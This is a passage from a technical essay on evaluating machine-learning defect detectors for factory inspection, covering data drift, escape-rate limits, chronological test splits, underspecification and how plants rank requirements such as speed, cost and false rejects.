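A network that recognized its own uncertainty would have done less harm, because the station could have sent doubtful parts to a person. But, as in Mascha's spiral experiment, a classifier can be confident far outside its training data. The reason lies in how it calculates confidence. A typical two-class network combines what it has found in the image into a single number, z, and converts this into a probability:

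p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability is 50% when z is 0, 95% when z is 3, and 99.995% when z is 10. Training pushes z up for one class and down for the other, so z depends on which side of the border between the classes an image lies and how far it is from that border. An image unlike anything in the training data can lie far from the border and so receive a very confident answer. Mascha adds that the formula pushes most outputs so close to 0 or 1 that they show little uncertainty.

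The network may also discard the evidence before it reaches this step. It learns to detect the features that separated good welds from defective ones in the training images, and nothing in training makes it keep other information. Mascha trained a second model to redraw each picture from the classifier's internal description of it. When an electrode was bent in a way that the training data didn't include, the redrawn picture looked like a normal weld, and the classifier accepted the part. This suggests that the classifier's description omitted the bend, although the second model had never seen such a part either and may have failed to redraw the bend.

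In a further test, Mascha used about 7,000 images from a second camera with different lighting and orientation. The classifier's own confidence flagged only 54% of them as unfamiliar, and this share varied widely between training runs. A much simpler method, which checks how well a few patterns common in the training images can rebuild a new image, flagged 99.8%.

In *Handling data drift in deep learning-based quality monitoring*, Bauer, Trattnig and colleagues (2025) studied friction stir welding, which joins metal with a rotating tool. They found that a model's confidence helped predict when it would fail if the model was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. Transformers, a newer network design, gave more useful confidence values under drift than other networks. The researchers advise engineers to look beyond accuracy when they choose a model.

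### False rejects on a circuit-board line

An inspection machine at Siemens rejected too many good circuit boards. The machine photographs the solder joints, derives measurements such as a component's offset or angle, and compares them with fixed limits. *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) covers every rejection on one line over 132 days. Operators found real defects in only 4,622 of the 440,274 records, about 1%.

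Pfab and Rothering used these data to test a model that would sit between the machine and the operator. It uses the measurements instead of the image and releases the rejects it classifies as good. An escape in this study is a real defect that the machine rejected and the model then released. Defects that the machine accepted aren't in the data and would be additional escapes.

Before the experiment, Pfab and Rothering set two targets they considered realistic for a factory. The model had to remove at least 40% of the false rejects from manual checking, and at most 1% of the real defects could escape. None of the four earlier studies closest to theirs had set a target for the work saved, and only one had set a target for escapes.

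### Metrics that include the targets

Accuracy is again almost useless because real defects are so rare in these data. A dummy model that labels every record a false reject is 99.2% accurate on the test data but lets every defect through. In the first round of the experiment, the dummy was more accurate than four of the five trained models.

F1 exposes the dummy, which scores 0, but it doesn't show whether a model meets the plant's limits. Pfab and Rothering calculate that a model can reach an F1 of 0.995 and still miss the targets. They therefore start from the two quantities that matter to the plant:

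v = false rejects released / all false rejects

s = real defects released / all real defects

The first is the saving in manual checks, and the second is the escape rate. They then build three "requirement-aware" metrics from them.

Constrained volume reduction judges a model at the threshold that engineers have already set:

cV = v, if s is below 1%

cV = 1% − s, otherwise

A model that releases 80% of the false rejects and 0.8% of the defects scores 0.80. One that releases 99% of the false rejects but 5% of the defects scores −0.04, which is negative because the model exceeded the escape limit.

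Volume reduction at target slip (V@S) is the largest saving any threshold could achieve on the test data while keeping escapes within 1%. The constrained area under the curve (cAUC) measures, across all thresholds, how much of the zone that meets both targets lies under the model's curve. It is negative if the curve misses the zone.

These metrics changed the choice of model. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, came first on all four standard metrics in the first round. But at its chosen threshold, it let 7.8% of defects escape, which gives a cV of −0.068.

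In the second round, Pfab and Rothering used the new metrics to tune the models and set their thresholds. Two models then met both targets on average over ten runs. One was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. The other was a balanced random forest, which trains its trees on more equal numbers of defects and false rejects.

### The same models on later data

Pfab and Rothering sorted the records by time and used only the first half to build the models. They split that half at random, with 80% for training and tuning and 20% for testing. They divided the second half into five slices, each about as large as the test set. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

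| Data | Balanced forest: escape rate | Balanced forest: false rejects removed | Random forest: escape rate | Random forest: false rejects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test set | 0.8% | 79.7% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| Later slice 1 | 7.3% | 67.5% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Later slice 2 | 5.3% | 48.7% | 14.6% | 52.4% |
| Later slice 3 | 8.6% | 65.3% | 15.0% | 65.4% |
| Later slice 4 | 9.4% | 78.0% | 10.9% | 76.0% |
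| Later slice 5 | 9.3% | 41.5% | 11.0% | 39.7% |

Both models exceeded the escape limit in every later slice, by a factor of 5 to 15. They still saved the planned amount of work, except in the last slice, where the random forest fell just short. A manager who watched only the workload at the manual station would have considered the project a success.

The failure began in the first slice, which covers roughly the first two weeks after the modelling period if production was steady. Escape rates then fluctuated without a clear trend. Slow ageing of the models therefore can't be the whole explanation. Either something changed near the halfway point, or the random test was too easy from the start.

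Defects became more common. They made up 0.8% of the test set but 1.05% of the whole recording, so their share in the second half must have been about 1.3%. If the study used all the records, an average slice contained about 570 defects. The balanced forest would have released about 45 of them, but the limit was five.

### Random and chronological splits

A random split places records from the same days, and even from the same boards, in both the training set and the test set. Suppose a fault in solder printing spoils 20 joints on one board in the same way. A random 80/20 split puts about 16 of them in the training set and four in the test set. Correct results on those four are little evidence that the model will catch next month's faults.

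This effect could easily occur in the Siemens data. Many records share a timestamp because the machine inspects many joints on each board. When Pfab and Rothering plotted the records for one type of inspection, they also found clusters that existed only during certain periods. With a random split, the model trains on examples from nearly every cluster that appears in the test set.

A chronological split trains a model on older data and tests it on newer data, which matches how the plant will use it. If a plant has ten days of records, it can train on days 1 to 8 and test on days 9 and 10. The test then includes whatever changed after day 8. Pfab and Rothering recommend checking the data for changes over time before choosing a split, or at least keeping the most recent records for the test. They also reviewed eight further studies of machine learning in circuit-board soldering and judged that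 seven had neglected changes over time.

A chronological split can still miss a problem if the collection period is short. At Osram, training on the first two days and testing on the third wouldn't have revealed a defect that appeared a month later. A single later test period can also be unusually easy or hard. In the Siemens data, the balanced forest removed 78.0% of the false rejects in one slice and 41.5% in the next, so testing on several later periods gives a fairer estimate of performance than testing on one.

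Some plants don't have the historical data they would need. In *Towards increased intelligence and automatic improvement in industrial vision systems*, Semeniuta, Dransfeld and colleagues (2018) studied a Norwegian factory that makes air-brake couplings. The colour of one metal washer varied from batch to batch, and rubber seals ranged from black to grey. The factory's vision systems used each image only for an immediate decision, so engineers had no stored record of how the parts had changed. Semeniuta and colleagues proposed saving the images with the inspection results.

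### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

Test results also overstate a model's performance if engineers choose the threshold after seeing the correct answers. V@S uses such a threshold to show what a perfect choice could achieve, whereas cV uses a threshold based only on what engineers would know in advance. After tuning with the new metrics, XGBoost had a V@S of 0.925 but a cV of only 0.16. With the best threshold, it could have removed 92.5% of the false rejects within the escape limit, but the method for setting the threshold rarely found the right value.

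That method was cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts, trains on four, finds the best threshold on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used to set a threshold. The final threshold is the average of the five. If the study used all the records, each part held about 280 defects, and a 1% limit allows only two of these to escape. Each threshold therefore depended on the scores of the few defects that looked most like good joints.

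Results also varied with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. A run that breaks the escape limit has a cV slightly below zero, while a successful run scores close to its full saving. The random forest's average cV of 0.61 therefore implies that about seven of its ten runs met the limit, and the balanced forest's average of 0.42 implies that about five did. A plant installs only one model, which may break the limit even if the average over ten runs is good.

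None of the earlier studies closest to this one reported more than a single run. One adjusted its thresholds until no defects escaped, apparently on the same data it used to report the result. Pfab and Rothering point out that a plant can't choose a threshold this way, because it doesn't know which future parts will be defective.

### Labels that change

The labels that a test treats as correct can be wrong. In the Siemens data, one operator at a time decided whether a joint was defective, and the operators changed during the 132 days. Pfab and colleagues warn that the operators' error rate is unknown and may have changed.

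When defects are rare, even a few mistakes by operators can distort the measured escape rate. Suppose operators check 100,000 rejected joints, of which 1,000 are defective, and wrongly mark one in every thousand good joints as a defect. That adds 99 false defects to the 1,000 real ones. A perfect model would release those 99 joints and appear to have missed 99 of 1,099 defects, an escape rate of 9%, which is within the range of the later slices.

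Label errors don't necessarily explain the Siemens result. If the operators had made such errors throughout, the random test should have given poor results too, but its escape rates were about 1%. A new operator or a stricter standard in the second half could explain the worse results on later data. Somebody may also have changed the inspection machine's program without the researchers' knowledge. The study shows that the models missed their targets on later data, but it can't show how much the models, the labels and the machine each contributed.

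At Osram, people changed the standard openly, and the plant could correct its labels. But a network trained on the old labels would have kept applying the old standard until someone retrained it, and its decisions would have scored as correct in a test that used the old labels.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even with correct labels and a fair threshold, a test may not distinguish between models that will behave differently in use. Suppose every defect in the training images has both a dark spot and a raised edge, and good parts have neither. A simple model scores each part as

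score = a × (dark spot) + b × (raised edge)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Any non-negative a and b that add up to 1 separate the parts perfectly at a threshold of 0.5. A model with a = 1 looks only at the spot, and one with b = 1 looks only at the edge. If a new lamp makes the spots invisible, the first model misses every defect and the second still catches them all. Nothing in the original test could have shown which one to install.

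A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data. Researchers already knew that many models can fit the same data, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identified this as a main reason models fail after deployment.

Underspecification is different from a conflict built into the data, such as when doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with ink. A model can then improve its test score by detecting the ink, so good training pushes every model toward the same shortcut. With underspecification, a good model exists among the candidates, but nothing in the training process favors it. The sign of underspecification is that identically trained models behave differently under new conditions.

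D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. With altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the effect depends strongly on the kind of change. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

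More training data helped but didn't remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with a larger network first trained on 300 million images. Its average accuracy on pixelated images was much higher, at 55.5%. But the accuracy of its copies still had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.09 on ordinary images.

Their medical example is closer to what happens when a plant replaces a camera. It used ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differed only in the random start of their final training. The models' AUROC varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera's set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that chance alone was unlikely to explain the difference in variation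 (p = 0.007).

The Siemens models also differed more from one another on later data. The standard deviation of the random forest's escape rate was 1.2 percentage points on the random test set and 7.4 in the first slice of later data. Underspecification may explain part of this, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because the seed also changed the random split and the threshold.

Training several copies of a model and picking the one with the best ordinary test score doesn't solve the problem, because that score doesn't show which copy will work best on the line. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour the application needs. For an inspection station, this means including test images taken with a second camera, under a dimmer lamp or in a later month.

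### From the laboratory to a warehouse

*Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, shows the same gap between a laboratory and a new site. The team wanted to train a detector once in a laboratory and install it in many warehouses without retraining. The detector inspects the forks of lifts that carry goods between floors. A model locates the parts of each fork's prongs, and fixed rules then check whether their spacing is normal.

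Liu and colleagues trained three models on 5,866 laboratory images and tested them on another 1,467. They scored the models by mean average precision, which measures how well a model finds and outlines the parts. Because the three scores were so close, the researchers expected the models to be about equally good at detecting damaged forks. They then ran the models on 1,089 images from a working warehouse.

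| Model | Laboratory score | False rejects at the warehouse | Accuracy at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 6.6% | 93.4% |

RTMDet had the second-best laboratory score but rejected almost everything at the warehouse. Liu and colleagues suggest that Grounding DINO did better because it uses a transformer, while the other two models use convolutional networks, an older design. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the models differ in other ways and the study reports only one result for each. The laboratory score may also have been the wrong measure, since a small error in a prong's position could barely change the score but still make the spacing rule give the wrong result.

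For each model, the accuracy and the false-reject rate add up to 100%. This happens when all the test images show normal forks, so the test apparently measured only false rejects, and a detector that accepted every image would have scored 100%. The images also came from only 20 forks in one lift, about 54 images of each, so they vary less than their number suggests.

Liu and colleagues propose rejecting a fork only after two or more alarms, and they expect this to reduce false rejects to zero. That is too optimistic, because if false alarms occur independently in 6.6% of images, a normal fork photographed 54 times has an 88% chance of at least two. Requiring two alarms in a row could work, but not if the same reflection causes a false alarm each time.

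The cameras caused problems before any model ran. At the warehouse in the table, one of two neighbouring lifts had its lowest fork position about a metre above the floor, too high for the floor-mounted camera used in the laboratory. The team moved the camera, but it then captured two forks at once, so they needed extra software to tell them apart. At another warehouse, existing wiring blocked the planned camera position, and a fisheye lens couldn't capture all the prongs. Liu and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 100,000 training images to cope with the varied backgrounds there. They have warehouse results from only one site and describe the work as an experiment, not a production system.

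### How common are such failures?

Case reports can show how a detector fails after a good test, but not how often this happens. Mascha had a monitoring system to present, and Pfab and Rothering wanted to improve research methods, so they had reason to describe a failure in detail. Companies may keep other failures private, and researchers may never write a paper about a detector that works. The published cases could therefore make such failures look more or less common than they are.

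The surveys of stalled pilot projects that Mascha cites don't settle the question either. A company can abandon a pilot even if the model works, because the project costs too much or nobody on site has the skills to run it. The review by Pfab and Rothering counts studies with weak test methods, not detectors that failed in use. Measuring the failure rate would require following a large group of detectors, selected before anyone knew how they would perform, and comparing each one's test results with its error rates after months on the line.

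## Which requirements should come first?

Plants have to choose among the detectors available now, which rarely rank the same way on every measure. One practical method is to sort the requirements into limits and objectives. A detector must meet every limit before the plant will consider it. The plant then chooses among the remaining detectors to improve the objectives as far as it can.

### Limits and objectives

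In symbols, the plant chooses the detector with the lowest running cost for which

e_c ≤ E in every condition c, and t ≤ T

Here e_c is the escape rate in condition c, and E is the highest escape rate the plant accepts. The detector needs time t per part, and the line allows time T. A requirement is a limit if no gain elsewhere can make up for missing it. Four usually qualify:

- Safety and law: a station that endangers workers or breaks a legal duty can't run, however much labour it saves.
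- The escape rate in the worst condition: a bad week can go unnoticed, because nobody re-checks accepted parts.
- Cycle time: a correct verdict is useless if the part has already passed the reject gate.
- A safe response to failure: if the camera freezes or dirt covers the lens, the station has to stop or send parts to an inspector instead of accepting them.

Prototypes often lack a safe response to failure because their developers don't need one. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 people who had put machine-learning models into service, mostly in technology, health care and finance. Developers watch a prototype's output on screen and notice when something looks wrong. In automated service nobody is watching, so engineers have to build checks to detect such problems.

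The escape rate is the most debatable limit, because the value formula already includes the cost of each escape. If the plant knew that cost and how often each condition would occur, it could add up the costs instead of setting a limit. It usually knows neither, so a limit protects it against a wrong estimate of either one.

A limit must also be as specific as the sample requirement for light and position. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) require a robustness claim to specify the system under test, the result it must achieve and the conditions in which it must do so. Baitieva and colleagues put an escape limit first when they compared models at a 2% escape rate, and the Siemens targets also capped escapes.

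False rejects, cost, ease of retraining and explanation are usually objectives, because the plant can trade them against one another. A detector with more false rejects may be the better buy if it costs much less. Slow retraining also counts against a detector. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that correcting a model in a regulated plant can take weeks to months, because the quality engineers who see its errors can't retrain it themselves. It proposes letting them edit PatchCore's stored descriptions of good parts directly.

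Explanation has some value, since heatmaps helped the Siemens workers catch more defects, but even a convincing heatmap can't compensate for a missed crack. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also notes that most inspection papers show heatmaps without checking whether the model's decision depends on the highlighted pixels.

### A choice between three models

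The figures in this example are invented. The line allows 200 milliseconds per part, and the plant accepts at most 1% escapes in any condition.

| Model | Average escape rate | Worst escape rate | False-reject rate | Time per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 4% | 0.5% | 80 ms |
| B | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 150 ms |
| C | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 600 ms |

Model B has the worst averages, but it is the only model that meets the limits on both speed and missed defects. Model C has the best averages but is three times too slow, and Model A misses too many defective parts in its worst condition (4%).

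On the earlier example line, choosing B over A costs €367 a day as long as conditions stay as they were in the test. With 100,000 parts a day, of which 100 are defective, B rejects about 1,500 good parts and A about 500. At 20 seconds per re-check and €30 an hour, the extra re-checks cost €167 a day in labour. B also lets 0.4 more defective parts escape on an average day, which adds €200 if each escape costs €500.

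In return, the plant gets protection against a change in conditions. Suppose both models do worst in dim light, which made up about 5% of the test, and A misses only 0.1% of defects in normal light. If dim light rises to a quarter of production time, the two models cost the same. If a lamp fails and the light stays dim, A lets four defective parts escape a day and B lets 0.9 escape, which makes B almost €1,400 a day cheaper. Several escapes in one delivery may also cost more than €500 each, because the customer may send back the whole batch.

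A plant that can guarantee its lighting would therefore waste money on B. The limit makes sense only if the bad condition could last longer than in the test, or if a cluster of escapes would be unusually harmful.

Engineers should also check why each limit exists before they reject a model. If parts arrive every 200 milliseconds but the reject gate is further down the line, C doesn't have to finish one part before the next arrives. Four copies of C on separate computers could take turns and together finish a part every 150 milliseconds. On a belt moving at 1 metre per second, the gate would have to be at least 60 cm beyond the camera. C would then meet both limits and save about €433 a day compared with B, before the cost of the extra computers. But if a robot has to put each part down in one of two places before it can pick up the next, each decision has to be made within 200 milliseconds,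 and C is too slow.

When no model meets every limit, the plant can buy faster computers, improve the station, or narrow the operating range and inspect by hand outside it. It should try all of these before raising the escape limit, because their costs are visible, unlike those of extra escapes.

### When the order changes

A later inspection of the accepted parts can relax the escape limit. If that inspection catches 90% of the defects that reach it, even in dim light, A's worst escape rate falls from 4% to 0.4%. A then meets the limit and is cheaper than B. The second inspection must not share A's weakness, so another camera under the same failing lamp would not work.

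A plant needs a strict limit on false rejects when it can't re-check every rejected part. Re-checking B's rejects, including the real defects, takes 8.9 hours a day. One re-checker on an eight-hour shift can't keep up, so either rejected parts pile up or the re-checker rushes. If the plant can't add staff, it has to limit false rejects to about 1.3%, which B doesn't meet.

The change is larger when every reject stops the line. At 30 seconds per stop, B's false rejects would halt production for 12.5 hours a day and C's for more than three. A plant that can spare one hour a day has to keep the false-reject rate below about 0.12%, which none of the three models achieves. Such a plant would do better to change the machine so that it diverts suspect parts without stopping the line.

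Ease of retraining becomes a limit if products change faster than the plant can update the detector. If a new variant arrives every month and each update takes six weeks, the detector is always out of date. Escapes can become an objective rather than a limit when the defects are cosmetic and cheap to fix, because the plant knows their cost well enough to trade them off against false rejects.

### How limits shaped a pharmaceutical line

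Ferrari and colleagues list accuracy, hardware and total cost of ownership as the three constraints on the design of the vial station they describe. The computer mounted on the machine and the limit of 500 milliseconds between acquisitions ruled out several options before anyone compared accuracy.

Their earlier design had a second network that outlined each defect pixel by pixel. They dropped it because the machine needs only a verdict and a rough location, which the first network already provides. They also avoided detectors that store descriptions of good images, as PatchCore does, partly because their memory use often grows with the training set. The machine's graphics card has 20 gigabytes of memory, half as much as the card used for training.

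The model takes about 0.17 milliseconds per patch, or roughly 10 milliseconds for the 60 patches of a strip, but the reported mean time for a whole strip is 0.4873, with no unit. If the unit is seconds, the station has only 13 milliseconds to spare, and even a small slowdown could exceed the time limit.

The client required the machine to be at least as accurate as the client's human inspectors on the same set of products. Each product went through the machine ten times and counted as correctly classified if the machine reached the right verdict at least seven times. The detector got 96.4% of products right, with an error rate between 3% and 4% for both good and defective ones. Ferrari and colleagues don't report the inspectors' score, so it's unclear whether the machine met this requirement.

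The seven-in-ten rule is lenient because a product on the line goes through the machine only once. A defect that the machine catches 90% of the time has a 98.7% chance of counting as detected under the rule, but in production the machine would miss one in ten such products. The rule probably made little difference here, since accuracy on single passes was almost the same, at 95.9%, with slightly different thresholds.

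"Real time" can mean very different speeds. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) describes a detector that needs about 50 milliseconds per image region on standard hardware. This is fast enough for a product with a few regions, but processing 60 regions in sequence would take three seconds, six times the slot on the vial line.

A faster model doesn't always speed up the station. At the Bosch needle station, Krishnaraj and Chopade found that turning the part and taking the pictures used about 55% of the cycle. Even a model that needed no time would shorten the cycle by less than 45%, because the remaining time also includes loading and unloading. The station was still 27.3% faster than manual inspection, and the ten fixed rules that removed most false rejects added almost no delay.

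Time limits can also make a detector less accurate by forcing it to use smaller images. Baitieva and colleagues tested models on images 256 and 512 pixels wide. With the larger images, which contain four times as many pixels, PatchCore passed 60.0% of good parts at a 2% escape rate, up from 40.9%. RD4AD passed 41.3%, down from 44.7%, so a plant should test the effect before paying for faster hardware.

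Memory is sometimes easier to save. In *Efficient Visual Anomaly Detection at the Edge*, Stropeni, Genilotti and colleagues (2026) cut PatchCore's total memory use by 79%. They compressed its stored descriptions, ran an approximate search over them, and compared only the closest candidates exactly. Models like this can run on small computers beside the production line, so the plant doesn't have to send its images to an outside data centre.

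### Patents and licences

A legal restriction can rule out a model even if it passes every technical test. Baitieva and colleagues left EfficientAD out of their comparison because a patent severely limits its commercial use. They considered this a real loss because in 2025 they knew of no freely available model that detected logical defects, such as missing components, well enough for production.

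Software licences have a similar effect. *Towards automatic smoke detector inspection* (2026) reports that recent versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast object detectors, use the AGPL-3.0 licence, which can oblige a company to publish the source code of a product built around the model. Paying for a separate licence removes this obligation for YOLOv11. RT-DETRv2, a competing model, has an Apache licence that allows commercial use without this obligation.

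According to *Flow Mismatching* (2026), the licences for MVTec AD and the Valeo images allow only non-commercial use, while VisA, another common test set, allows commercial use. A supplier that trains or tunes a product on public images should check their terms before spending months on development, since the checks take an hour or two.

### Changing the station instead of the model

A plant can often meet a robustness requirement by keeping conditions steady, so that the model has less variation to handle. Bhatkal (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of In-line AI Vision Systems*, recommends a dedicated light at a fixed angle and distance, a camera enclosure, and an air purge to keep dust off the camera. On fast lines, he suggests triggering the camera directly with an electrical signal, because routing the signal through the machine's controller can delay the picture until the part has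 moved. Bhatkal works for a supplier of vision systems and gives no measurements, but his advice is consistent with the tests in which changes in light and viewpoint reduced accuracy.

In the three-model example, suppose a €10,000 enclosure prevents the dim light that makes A fail. If no other condition pushes A's escape rate above 1%, the plant can use A instead of B. A's escape rate then stays at 0.1%, and the plant saves about €467 a day in re-checks and escapes, which recovers the cost of the enclosure in about 21 days of production.

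However, the purchase price is only part of the cost. Somebody has to design the enclosure and fit it into the machine, and production has to stop during installation. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) reports one robot maker's estimate that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot itself. The figure doesn't apply directly to a camera enclosure, but it is a warning against budgeting for equipment alone. The plant also has to maintain the lamp and enclosure, because A is safe only while the lamp works and the enclosure stays closed.

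Lighting can also make defects easier to see. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (Erkinov, 2026) proposes combining two kinds of light to inspect woven carpet. Diffuse light shows stains and uneven colour, while light from a low angle casts shadows that reveal broken threads and crushed pile, and no single exposure shows both kinds of defect well.

Erkinov also calculates the camera resolution this requires:

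N = kW / d

A plant should settle the smallest defect that matters before it compares models, because that size affects how many cameras it needs and how much data they produce. For a carpet 4 metres wide, detecting 0.5 mm defects with three pixels per defect requires 24,000 pixels across the width, which takes three cameras with 8,192 pixels each. Halving the defect size to 0.25 mm raises the number of cameras to six. The cameras also have to record twice as many lines per second, so the amount of data quadruples.

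The plant can even change the part. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, designed printed patches that make an object easier for a model to recognize. They reversed the usual attack on neural networks and searched for the patch δ that most reduces the model's error:

δ* = arg min L(x + δ, y)

A patch covering 5% of the image raised the model's accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 kinds of image damage, such as blur and noise, although the researchers had used none of these to design it.

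Salman and colleagues mention factory parts as a possible use, but the method suits identification better than defect detection. They design each patch for a known class of object. A good part and a scratched one would carry the same patch, so the patch can't help the model distinguish them. The patch could help a station recognize the part variant or locate the part, and the plant could print it on the carrier instead of the product.

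Variation in the parts themselves is harder to remove. An enclosure would not help the Norwegian coupling factory, where the colour of a washer changed from batch to batch. The factory could demand a more consistent colour from its supplier, but it would pay extra for every washer. At an extra tenth of a cent each, 100,000 washers a day would add €100 a day for as long as production lasts. A more tolerant model is often cheaper in such cases, provided the plant has images of the whole range of colours.

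### What practitioners rank highest

Surveys of people who build machine-learning systems broadly support putting reliability ahead of explanation. For *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 22 practitioners to rate 30 qualities. The five rated most important were reliability, testability, ease of deployment, functional correctness and robustness. Explainability was among the bottom five, along with portability and the ability to adapt a model to a related task.

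When Lewis and colleagues asked practitioners which properties they test or should test, accuracy and similar measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, far more than anything else. Response time accounted for about 6%, drift came up only twice and ease of retraining once. Lewis and colleagues suspect that practitioners rated maintenance low because they were focused on getting systems to work today. A plant that expects to use its detector for years should probably give ease of retraining more weight than these practitioners did.

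Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, surveyed a larger sample of 188 practitioners from 25 countries in early 2022. Respondents could choose several qualities as critical to their projects. About 70% chose data quality, 43% model reliability, 41% system performance and 38% explainability. Around 11% said their projects didn't consider such requirements, and 17% said nobody wrote requirements down.

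Data quality is more a way to meet the limits than a property of the detector. Its high rank still makes sense for inspection, because the plant can't check a 1% escape limit without enough correctly labelled defective parts.

The studies differ on how important explainability is. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists and concluded that explainability was one of the new requirements machine learning brings. More than a third of the 2022 respondents considered it critical, but it ranked near the bottom in the 2025 survey by Lewis and colleagues. The studies asked different people different questions, so these results don't show that interest fell. A bank that has to justify refusing a loan needs explanations more than a factory that can examine a rejected part under a microscope.

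Some surveys are little help in ranking requirements because respondents support nearly all of them. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners about 43 requirements for checking robustness. They found that 81% of the ratings were positive and classed 41 of the requirements as strongly supported. It is easy to agree that a requirement matters when supporting it doesn't mean giving up another. The ten practitioners interviewed by Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* also considered such requirements important, but had few established ways to define or measure them.

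Sanneman and colleagues interviewed nine robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers during visits in Europe. By contrast, the companies mentioned costs far more often than anything else when asked how they decide whether to automate. One manufacturer put flexibility second, and a carmaker said flexibility was hard to include in a profit calculation because nobody agrees on how to measure it.

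The same interviews suggest that companies consider cost only after a machine has met certain minimum standards. Two robot makers said a typical minimum target was 16,000 hours of operation. The carmaker said new robot arms were easy to program but weren't robust enough for its factories, so they weren't speeding up its projects. Sanneman and colleagues warn against treating how often a topic came up as a measure of its importance.

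*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a more recent assessment from Siemens, sets out 149 criteria for industrial use and applies them to 324 models that control robots. A language model made most of the judgments, and experts checked the method. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most did well in one narrow area. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress depends less on benchmark scores than on safety, speed, robust perception and affordable integration.

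Their list includes both limits and objectives, and it counts the criteria met but does not show which ones a plant could do without. None of these studies asked people who run inspection stations to choose between escapes, speed and false rejects, so they offer only indirect support for any particular order.

### Robustness, business results or data first?

Judging detectors only by how much their performance drops would favour B over C, even though C has a lower escape rate in its worst condition than B has on average. Putting robustness first is a reasonable response to detectors that do well in the laboratory and fail on the line, but the worst-condition escape limit already covers much of that concern.

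Owotogbe and colleagues warn that extra robustness can reduce accuracy, efficiency or explainability, and can make deployment more expensive. Salman and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a classifier to withstand image compression substantially lowered its accuracy on ordinary images. Once a detector meets its limits throughout the operating range, the plant usually gains more by reducing false rejects than by adding robustness.

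Others would start with the business result, because a plant buys a detector to save money or improve quality. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a cell at the manufacturer Silverline that supports this view. Its detector was only about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false rejects of the white version of the product. Requiring 99% accuracy first would have ruled the system out, yet it cut the time for a quality check from 82 seconds to 61, a reduction of 25% against a target of 10%.

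Operators work alongside the cell and can correct a false reject on the spot. But eye tracking showed that they looked at the product 82% less often while the cell was running, so they were less likely to notice a defect that the detector missed. The time saved doesn't measure whether more defects escaped. Several operators were wary of leaving quality decisions to the system. A business measure has to include escaped defects, and the plant still needs a limit on them when their cost is uncertain.

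Business figures can also overstate the detector's benefit. Erkinov cites a loss of about €50,000 a day at the carpet factory, which is the estimated cost of a bottleneck if new looms produce more than the later stages can handle. Better inspection would prevent only the part of that loss that inspection causes.

Erkinov argues mainly for a third approach, which is to install the system early and treat the images it collects as one of its main products. Defects are rare and specific to each plant, so the data for a good model don't exist on the first day. The proposal starts with an anomaly detector trained on good carpet. Inspectors judge whatever it flags and label the real defects, and engineers use these labels to train classifiers that gradually take over the routine cases.

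Osram's experience gives this some support, since its weld station became reliable only after about a year of monitoring and retraining. Erkinov's figures for how quickly the inspectors' workload would fall are only illustrative. More labelled defects may also help less than expected. Baitieva and colleagues trained two models with 1,000 images of defective Valeo parts, and the better one passed 21.3% of good parts at a 2% escape rate. MSFlow passed 26.6% without training on any defects.

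The images may also be biased. If inspectors label only what the first detector flags, the defects it misses never enter the training data, and later models can miss the same kinds of defects. The plant can reduce this risk by having inspectors also check a random sample of unflagged parts. Some training images labeled good will contain defects too, because inspectors can miss up to a quarter of certain types. When Baitieva and colleagues replaced 16% of the good training images with defective ones, PatchCore's AUROC fell from 89.2 to 84.7.

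A plant can install a detector early and still set strict limits, as long as people continue to inspect every part. The detector can then miss many defects without causing more to escape, provided the inspectors don't become less careful because it is there. The escape limit applies once the plant lets the detector accept parts on its own.

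## How can reliability be shown before the line depends on the detector?

Before a plant stops inspecting every part by hand, it needs evidence that the detector's escape rate is below the required limit. That evidence can come only from testing the detector on defective parts, and a good production line makes very few of them.

### How many defects a test needs

The simplest test runs n defective parts past the detector, which passes only if it rejects them all. If its true escape rate is p and each part is an independent trial, the chance that it misses none is

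(1 − p)^n

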